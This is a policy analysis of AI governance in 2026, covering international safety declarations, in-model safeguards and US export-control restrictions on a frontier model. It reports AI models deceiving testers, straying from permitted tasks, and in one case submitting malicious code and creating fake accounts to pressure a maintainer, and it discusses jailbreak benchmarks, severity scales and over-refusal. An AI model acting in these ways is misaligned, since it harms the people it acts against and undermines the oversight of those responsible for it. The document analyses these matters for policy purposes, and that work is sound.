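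The wording is weaker on the harder subjects. The signers "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but promise no specific action. The text sets no deadlines and no level of risk at which a developer must stop. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, and the wording makes that complaint hard to dispute.

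The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signing on the day. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers are absent. Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, so support seems to have grown. He also wants market access to depend on agreement with the principles, which would make the declaration a trade measure.

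In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked UN members to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight, and help for countries that can't put these into practice alone. He wants the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), so his successor will inherit the deadline. The summit also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, but neither this document nor Guterres's proposal obliges developers to do any testing.

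A week later Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027. It has four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. At present these are aims that almost any government could endorse. The details of the new international standards matter far more, and AISI is due to publish them for discussion before the G20's next meeting in Miami.

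The Dumfries House Principles followed in early December. King Charles had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts conferences on British-American relations, drafted ten principles over the next two months. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the signers. The signers promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control, and they endorse fairness, prudence, human dignity and environmental protection. LaCasse finds it unclear whether the principles are binding. Their main achievement may be who signed them, since Google and Nvidia had not joined the Paris Call.

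The year's texts show considerable agreement but impose hardly any obligations. Most of them include human control, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which suggests that a minimum standard would not start from scratch. This overlap is weaker evidence that the signers would accept a standard that required them to give something up.

### Whether anyone knows what to test

A common test is only useful if it measures the right thing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* finds no consensus on which risks are most pressing. It also finds major uncertainty about how to evaluate future systems, and so about what a binding rule should require. This objection is more serious for shared standards than for the other two responses, because shared standards are meant to give everyone the same answer. Separate national tests may expose each other's mistakes,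 but if every country adopts the same bad test, every developer learns to pass it.

Practical evidence supports the objection. When government institutes first tested the same model jointly in 2024, they found that small differences in method changed the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have also become better at telling a test from real use. A good result may therefore mean only that the model behaved well during the test. Fable 5 was heavily tested before launch, but Amazon's researchers still got past its safeguards. The model would presumably have passed any test that the two governments and Anthropic had agreed on in May.

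Supporters reply that a standard can set the procedure for testing while leaving the tests themselves open to improvement. The EU code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the required tests improve as methods do. Governments could agree on who tests a model, how much access testers have, what they record and whom they tell, without first agreeing on the best hacking test. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (AFP, The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a modest start of this kind, with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

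Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy when he addressed the Security Council on 24 November. He said these earned public trust because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Aviation is the best example for his purpose. Regulators agreed on how to investigate accidents and share the findings before they had a complete theory of safe flight, and then changed the rules as they learned why aircraft crashed. Guterres wants the same openness about serious AI incidents and near misses.

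Learning from accidents is harder with AI than with aviation. A crash is hard to miss, and an aircraft design stays in service for decades, so there is time to apply the lessons. An AI system can help someone do harm without anybody tracing it back to the system, and developers replace their models every few months. The argument is still strong enough to justify common rules on reporting, outside access and record-keeping now, but not a worldwide pass mark, because nobody can yet say with much confidence what score a dangerous model would get.

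### Whether the United States and China would join

Most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, and neither government signed the Paris Call. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX". The US government was hostile to UN rules before the present disputes. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI.

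The two governments have nevertheless been talking to each other. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, and the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That was probably wise, because chip controls are the subject they are least likely to agree on, and both would find a warning about an out-of-control AI system useful whatever their views on chips. Their first AI dialogue took place the same month, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

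Xi Jinping then visited Washington. According to the Chinese account in *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The next meeting was due in November.

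On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). The EU code and the Paris Call address the same subjects, so the two governments have at least accepted the agenda. A week later, the meeting had not yet taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). The channel can't do much until they settle this. If officials in Washington and Beijing have different ideas of what counts as a serious incident, one side will not report events that the other would have wanted to hear about. A shared definition would be a small international standard, but an unusually valuable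 one because the United States and China had both agreed to it.

There is also some precedent in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI and which both countries signed at a British summit in 2023. They could probably both sign because it required nothing specific of them. Burnham faces the same difficulty with the G20. He describes Britain as an "honest broker" with ties to the EU, the United States and China, all of which are G20 members. But the G20 works by consensus, so the Manchester Compact can include only what every member accepts.

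The other reply is that standards can work, at least in part, without the two governments. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that "middle powers", influential countries that rank below the two superpowers, increasingly see the need to cooperate. Together they control markets that developers want to sell to. EU law already binds American companies that sell in Europe, whether or not Washington approves, and several of those companies signed the Paris Call even though their government did not.

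The United States may also arrive at similar requirements on its own. In September the White House reached a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with major developers, which The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation. LaCasse reports that the developers have until 31 December to set up safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent committees to review compliance. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline. Companies that meet the deadlines will have outside evaluators who could apply an international test as well as an American one.

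This second reply works for American companies with customers in Europe, which build a large share of frontier models. It is much weaker for Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download without the developer doing business in their country, and weaker still for models that a company uses only internally. In both cases, a standard needs the support of the developer's own government.

That support may depend on events. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress towards global governance might become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The autumn's diplomacy followed a summer of disturbing incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and it produced talks and declarations much faster than binding rules. A worse incident might lead governments to agree binding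 rules sooner. Governments under pressure tend to adopt whatever text is ready, so the standards AISI is now drafting could matter even if the G20 does not agree to them in 2027.

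## The case for safeguards within AI systems

Even if the G20 adopts the standards AISI is drafting, people will still ask models for ransomware, and something has to stop the models from supplying it. Safeguards work at the moment of the request and apply to every user. Their supporters argue that only a small share of requests are dangerous, so safeguards can target those and leave the rest alone.

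### Blocking requests instead of people

The June order restricted access to Fable 5 by nationality. As written, it barred the security staff of a Canadian hospital but allowed an American extortionist to use the model. A classifier that blocks requests for ransomware stops the extortionist and lets the hospital staff keep working. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer such a classifier, since a blocked request costs it much less than a lost customer.

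The security executives who signed the June open letter wanted the models for their own work. According to SC Media, they argued that the bypass had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive ability. Defenders have decades of old code to check, and the signers wanted them to find the flaws before adversaries did. They also thought the order could help America's adversaries more than hurt them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026).

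Anthropic and the signers agreed about the order but only partly about safeguards. If code review is harmless, a filter should not block it, but Anthropic brought Fable 5 back online by training a classifier that blocks more code review.

A request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A consultant hired by a bank to break into its network may type the same words as a thief. In its rules for Fable 5's classifiers, published in July, Anthropic concedes that context separates the two cases, namely who is doing the work and who authorised it. A safeguard that checks only the request must therefore allow both people or refuse both. To deal with this, developers combine several safeguards, some of which check who is making the request.

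### The layers

A developer can start by removing dangerous material from the training data, because a model can't easily pass on what it never learned. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it launched in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. Data removal may work better against biological weapons, where more of the danger lies in specialised knowledge that few ordinary users need. It also has an advantage for open-weight models, because someone who downloads one can switch off a filter,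 but restoring missing knowledge requires finding the material and training the model on it.

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it when it declines them and when it answers harmless ones. They continue until it makes the same distinction with requests that were not in the training. This safeguard works wherever the model runs, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

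Classifiers are separate from the model, so a provider can replace one within days without retraining the model itself. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 divide cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, new malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
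| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

The bypass in Amazon's report falls in the third row if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials feared that it opened the second.

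An attacker can also divide a job into requests that each look harmless. Monitoring can detect this from patterns across many requests, usually after the model has answered them, so it will often miss the first harmful answer but may prevent later ones. Investigators need records to find these patterns, and Anthropic admits that retaining Fable 5 data for 30 days causes real problems with customers. A law firm or a hospital, for example, might object.

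Trusted access lets vetted users do some of the work that the classifiers block. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for wider use of "know your customer" checks, like those banks make before opening an account, scaled to the risk. Trusted access depends on who the user is, so it departs from the principle that a safeguard should treat every user alike. But a provider can ask what customers do and which systems they have permission to test, and the answers are better evidence of risk than nationality.

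Supporters call combining safeguards "defence in depth". If refusal training, a classifier and monitoring each missed one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 1,000 would get past all three. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compares such layers to an aircraft that can land safely after one engine fails. This comparison overstates the protection, because engines don't usually fail through deliberate attack, whereas an attacker will try different wordings until one gets through every layer. More than one in 1,000 harmful requests are therefore likely to get through, though still fewer than with any single layer.

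Much of the work on safeguards is recent. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, partly to start improving them. A month later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), a survey by the industry's own association, still described safeguards for frontier risks as "nascent".

### The price of a safety margin

A classifier in effect scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. At any cutoff, the classifier will block some harmless requests, allow some dangerous ones, or both. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

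Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests misses 10. If it also blocks 2% of the 999,000 harmless requests, it produces 19,980 false alarms. Fewer than one in twenty of the 20,970 blocked requests are then harmful. Even with a very good classifier, most blocked requests would be harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

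The developer can move the threshold in either direction:

| Threshold (illustrative) | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 95%, 0.5% false alarms | 50 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Middle: catches 99%, 2% false alarms | 10 | 19,980 | 5% |
| Strict: catches 99.9%, 10% false alarms | 1 | 99,900 | 1% |

Going from the loose setting to the middle one stops 40 more harmful requests and blocks 14,985 more harmless ones, or about 375 for each harmful request stopped. Going from the middle setting to the strict one stops only nine more harmful requests and blocks 8,880 more harmless ones for each. Blocking that many harmless requests to stop one harmful request would be easily justified if it could shut down a city's water supply, but absurd if it could only deface a website.

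A safety margin means setting safeguards more strictly and accepting the resulting false alarms. Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5 so that it could offer the model's other abilities to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had complained about the restrictions even before the June order.

The last column of the table matters for monitoring because a provider can't reasonably close an account over one block if 95% of blocked requests are innocent. The provider has to wait for a pattern of blocked requests, which a careful attacker will try to avoid creating.

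### Rating a jailbreak

Someone will always find a way past some safeguard, so developers and governments need to know which jailbreaks matter. At present they argue about it case by case. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Even with those contacts, he describes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* companies that listen to a report but dispute its severity, set their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee that they will act.

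The scale that Anthropic drafted with its partners in Project Glasswing scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of offensive tasks for which it works. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it, and a jailbreak that is already public gets the top score.

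The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the technique has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software or if no repair is possible soon.

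Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have scored high. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of what one jailbreak adds, but it means that scores will fall as other models get better at hacking, even though the world becomes more dangerous.

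The bypass reported in June rates CJS-0 on the scale, based on Anthropic's evidence. If weaker public models could do the same work, the capability gain was zero and the other three questions don't apply.

The government worried about what the technique might do against harder targets. If it had also led Fable 5 to flaws that only Mythos could find, the capability gain would have been large. Breadth would probably have been high too. Ease of weaponization would have been somewhat lower because of the manual steps Moussouris described, and discoverability would have depended on how closely Amazon held its report. The rating could have been anywhere from the middle of the scale to near the top. It depends on the result of one experiment, running the technique on code with flaws that other models can't find. The scale would not have settled the argument on 12 June, but both sides could have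 used it to decide what to test that afternoon.

Readers have good reason to be wary of a scale whose main author had just lost access to its own product over a jailbreak. The rule that scoring ends at zero gain also matches the argument Anthropic made in June. The rule is sensible anyway, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever chooses the comparison models and test targets, and a developer should not make those choices alone. Anthropic also promises to start deploying fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, which is a commitment to repair the model rather than withdraw it.

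The latest version comes from the Frontier Model Forum, which proposed a system in November for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS is useful largely because software makers, their customers and governments all use the same numbers. The jailbreak scale is still an industry proposal, so a government could reach its own view of severity, as the Commerce Department did in June.

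### What outside testers have found

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used the same method to attack four leading models. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from known techniques and had experts assemble 500 more. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas, covering cyberattacks and several kinds of weapons.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
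|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

This test is the best evidence for safeguards. All four companies could have used the same published defences, and two of them stopped everything the testers tried. The testers also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two successful models, so the result was not limited to one release. The new classifier that Anthropic had added to Fable 5 two weeks earlier does not fully explain it either.

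A model that scores zero on this test could still be vulnerable. Finding no successful attacks in 1,000 random attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of almost four in 1,000. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so hundreds of thousands of working combinations could remain. Timm and colleagues also left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to the model's replies. They say that failing the test shows the developer has neglected known defences, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the model is secure.

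Progress in one area may not carry over to another. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas. Other developers have weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found in May that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98 to 100% of attempts, depending on the area. One public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on the new one without changes.

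Attackers can choose whichever model has the worst safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its July test, argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. That is somewhat too strong, because the model with the weakest safeguards may also be less capable. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both flagship models, so an attacker who used either in July would have given up little capability.

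Safeguards also vary among newer models. The security company Gray Swan tests how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if each attempt were independent, they would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries with the OpenAI model and 12 with Google's. Monitoring helps because fifty requests for help with chemical weapons from one account are hard to mistake for curiosity.

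Downloaded models lack that protection. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 prompts, first as written and then altered by known jailbreak techniques. The alterations raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. This increase, termed the "resilience gap", was about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may be robust, or they may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. Automated judges also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

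A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only unsafe answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that also measures whether a model answers harmless requests. If buyers and governments pay attention to such scores, a developer can no longer look safe simply by making its model refuse more requests.

### Developers as judges of their own models

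The developer usually decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and it can decide to hold back a model. OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

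Giving up a flagship release is expensive, so this is real evidence that internal tests can restrain a company, but it is a single case. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and interpreted the results, and outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. They also wouldn't hear about a model that narrowly passed when it should have failed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the public has to rely mostly on the company's assurance that it fixed whatever was wrong with the earlier version.

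The companies' written rules leave them much discretion. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Outside testing often depends on the developer's consent. In the same month that OpenAI shelved its model, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. Microsoft, which develops and sells AI itself, now wants governments to make testing of the most advanced models mandatory before release, which suggests that it doubts voluntary testing will last.

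### Open weights and unintended actions

The safeguards that performed best in July offer little protection against two kinds of risk, one of which comes from open-weight models. Data removal and refusal training are the only safeguards that remain in a model after it is downloaded, and refusal training is easy to undo. For example, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro somewhat less capable in order to make it safer, but the model that anyone can now download still scores 81% on a hacking test. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months, so strong safeguards on a hosted model may delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

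The other risk comes from the model's own behaviour. In July 2026, testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models under evaluation had taken unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. This caused no real-world harm. No user had asked for any of these actions, so a filter looking for harmful requests would have missed them, but a classifier that also checks what a model does might have caught them.

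On 29 November, AI Security Institute directors De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that no known method ensures that a model acts as intended. Three days later, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) repeated that developers can't yet guarantee this and that alignment is unsolved.

The letter is a serious objection to relying on safeguards alone, but they are still useful. Developers can make bad behaviour rarer, though they can't rule it out, and a low failure rate is good enough for many uses. It is much less reassuring when a model works unsupervised for days with access to other people's systems, because a single failure in 10,000 tasks could do serious harm. It is sounder to add measures that still work when the model misbehaves. AISI has done this for its own tests, with stronger isolation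 and closer monitoring, on the principle that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is harder for a company that gives a model access to its email, code and bank accounts, because the model can't do its work if it is fully isolated.

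## The case for state access restrictions

On 12 June, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether a safeguard had failed badly enough to matter. Supporters of state access restrictions think the government should settle such disagreements, because it is responsible for national security in a way that no company is. A state can also act the same day, without its rivals' agreement, and punish anyone who disobeys.

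### Why a state might act alone

David Sacks made the argument most directly. His post of 13 June, reproduced on the blog page *anthropic 13 june 2026* (2026), describes Fable 5 as Mythos with guardrails, so anyone who gets past the guardrails has Mythos. On this view, the government could act before an attack once it knew that the guardrails were weak and that Anthropic would neither fix them nor withdraw the model. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon and asked the government to regulate it. This is a fair point, because Anthropic had considered Mythos too disruptive for the public that spring and could have expected officials to worry about it in June.

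Sacks does not usually favour regulation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, notes that President Trump rejected a stronger executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. Sacks's support for the June order therefore counts for somewhat more than support from someone who usually favours regulation, although he was also defending an administration he still advised.

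On 12 June, requests failed but the letter worked within five hours, which illustrates the value of legal force. An international testing institute could only have made requests. The Commerce Department also needed no other country's consent, whereas Guterres hopes for a shared framework within a year. The order could not restrict Chinese models, but a government that thinks its own companies make the most dangerous models won't see this as a reason to wait.

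Governments may also know things that companies don't. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* could not establish how officials had learned of the suspected access to Mythos or which organisation was involved. If the information came from intelligence agencies, Anthropic could not have weighed the risk itself. Governments are also accountable to voters, who can remove them for getting such a decision wrong but have no say in who runs Anthropic. The accountability argument is weaker for the foreigners whom the order cut off, because they can't vote the government out.

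In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the legal side of the government's case. Export controls have always covered software and know-how as well as goods. They exist to govern "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. A frontier model that can find flaws in a hospital's network fits that description well.

Some groups outside the government and the AI companies defend the related principle that a foreign adversary should not be able to rent what it may not buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) argues that foreign bad actors can use advanced American chips through cloud services, despite the controls on shipping them. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), published on 25 June while Fable 5 was still offline, makes the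 same case from a more hawkish position. Both groups were asking Congress to pass a law and were mainly concerned with chips. Their arguments support access restrictions in general, but not necessarily an unannounced letter about one company's chatbot.

### From the 2018 Act to a letter to one company

Congress gave the executive branch its current export control powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

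An exporter may need a licence because of what it is sending. BIS keeps a control list with a code for each entry, and the exporter checks whether the entry for its item requires a licence for the destination. An exporter may also need a licence because of who will receive the item or how they will use it, even if the item is ordinary, such as an office laptop bound for a military-intelligence agency in Russia.

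The company then applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides under a stated review policy. That policy can matter as much as the licence requirement. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for certain chips going to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still had to apply but had a much better chance of approval.

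The deemed export rule applies the same system inside the United States. If an employer in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil, and the employer may need a licence. The rule does not apply to sharing with US citizens or permanent residents. For a frontier developer with many foreign researchers, a control on its models would therefore affect its own staff before it affected sales.

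An "is informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received, binds only the company that gets it, and BIS can send it confidentially. This is useful when officials learn of a suspicious shipment the day before it leaves, because a public rule would come too late and might warn the buyer. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) finds that BIS is using such letters more often and notes that Nvidia received one in 2025 about products for China.

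The June letter was much broader than an order to stop a shipment. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Commerce restricted every foreign national under its military-intelligence provision, which applies to a limited set of countries. Commerce also did not explain in the letter which intelligence uses the models would serve. The government could reply that a company unable to distinguish Russian intelligence officers from other foreign nationals has to exclude them all. That is a reasonable practical argument, but it is hard to find a basis for it in the provision itself.

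### Whether using a model is an export

All these rules apply only when something is exported or released. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. No court has decided whether sending that text is an export.

The government's best argument is that competitors can use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, selling those answers starts to look like selling the technology gradually. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that policymakers increasingly think of access to a capability as a strategic transfer, even when the underlying technology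 never moves.

Rozenshtein raises the narrower possibility that the model's answers are themselves technology. Software for conducting cyberattacks can be a controlled item, so a model that explains to a foreign user how to build it may be exporting the necessary information. Answers on unrelated subjects, such as baking, would not count. This theory fits the danger much better, but it does not fit the letter, which named the two models and identified no class of answers. Justifying a ban on all foreign use would also require arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers. That argument returns to the dispute over Amazon's report.

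BIS's own earlier statements support the other side. In 2009 it advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS also held in several opinions that a company exports nothing when it hosts commercial software on an American server for foreigners to use, as long as they cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary Fable 5 subscriber seems to meet these conditions.

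The deemed-export rule poses a separate difficulty because it requires a "release" of technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that merely potential access doesn't either. Harvard Law Review compares a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of software that computers run and people mostly can't read. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answer should not count as a controlled release just because distillation is possible.

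This comparison works better for foreigners in the United States than for users in other countries, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, BIS's opinions on hosted software are the stronger objection. Together, the two objections make the government's reading hard to support for ordinary users, both in the United States and abroad. The government has a much stronger case for restricting foreign employees who can handle the weights, since both Rozenshtein and *Harvard Law Review* regard the weights as technology. The order therefore probably had a sound basis for some of Anthropic's staff but a doubtful one for its customers.

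Anthropic might also have used an exception for widely disseminated software, but this would have been awkward to argue alongside the claim that users never receive the software.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, require licences for it and impose penalties. The US House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version a few weeks earlier. The bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), and does not appear to have become law since. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

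Both critics and supporters of the June order can cite the bill. Critics ask why the House would vote to give BIS a power it already had. Supporters can point to Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which states that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. A law may cover something it does not mention, and Congress often passes laws to remove doubt. But BIS had spent years telling companies that cloud services were not exports, so the critics have the stronger argument.

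Even if the bill passed, it might not cover a chatbot, because its supporters wrote it with rented chips in mind. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief that favours giving BIS the power, finds that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

The president could try sanctions law instead. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, which shows that the government can restrict remote services when a statute allows it. However, the sanctions statute protects "informational materials", and Legion's lawsuit argued that this protection covers Fable 5. According to Harvard Law Review, this route is even shakier than export law.

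### Chips, weights, access and timing

A state that wants to restrict access has to choose what to restrict. The United States has tried four options in less than two years.

| Restricted item | American measure | Who must act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rule on remote access, November 2026 | Chip exporters and data centres | In force |
| Weights | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Developers of the largest closed models | Repealed |
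| Hosted access | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | One company | Lifted, but Commerce may restore it |
| Timing of release | Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | In force |

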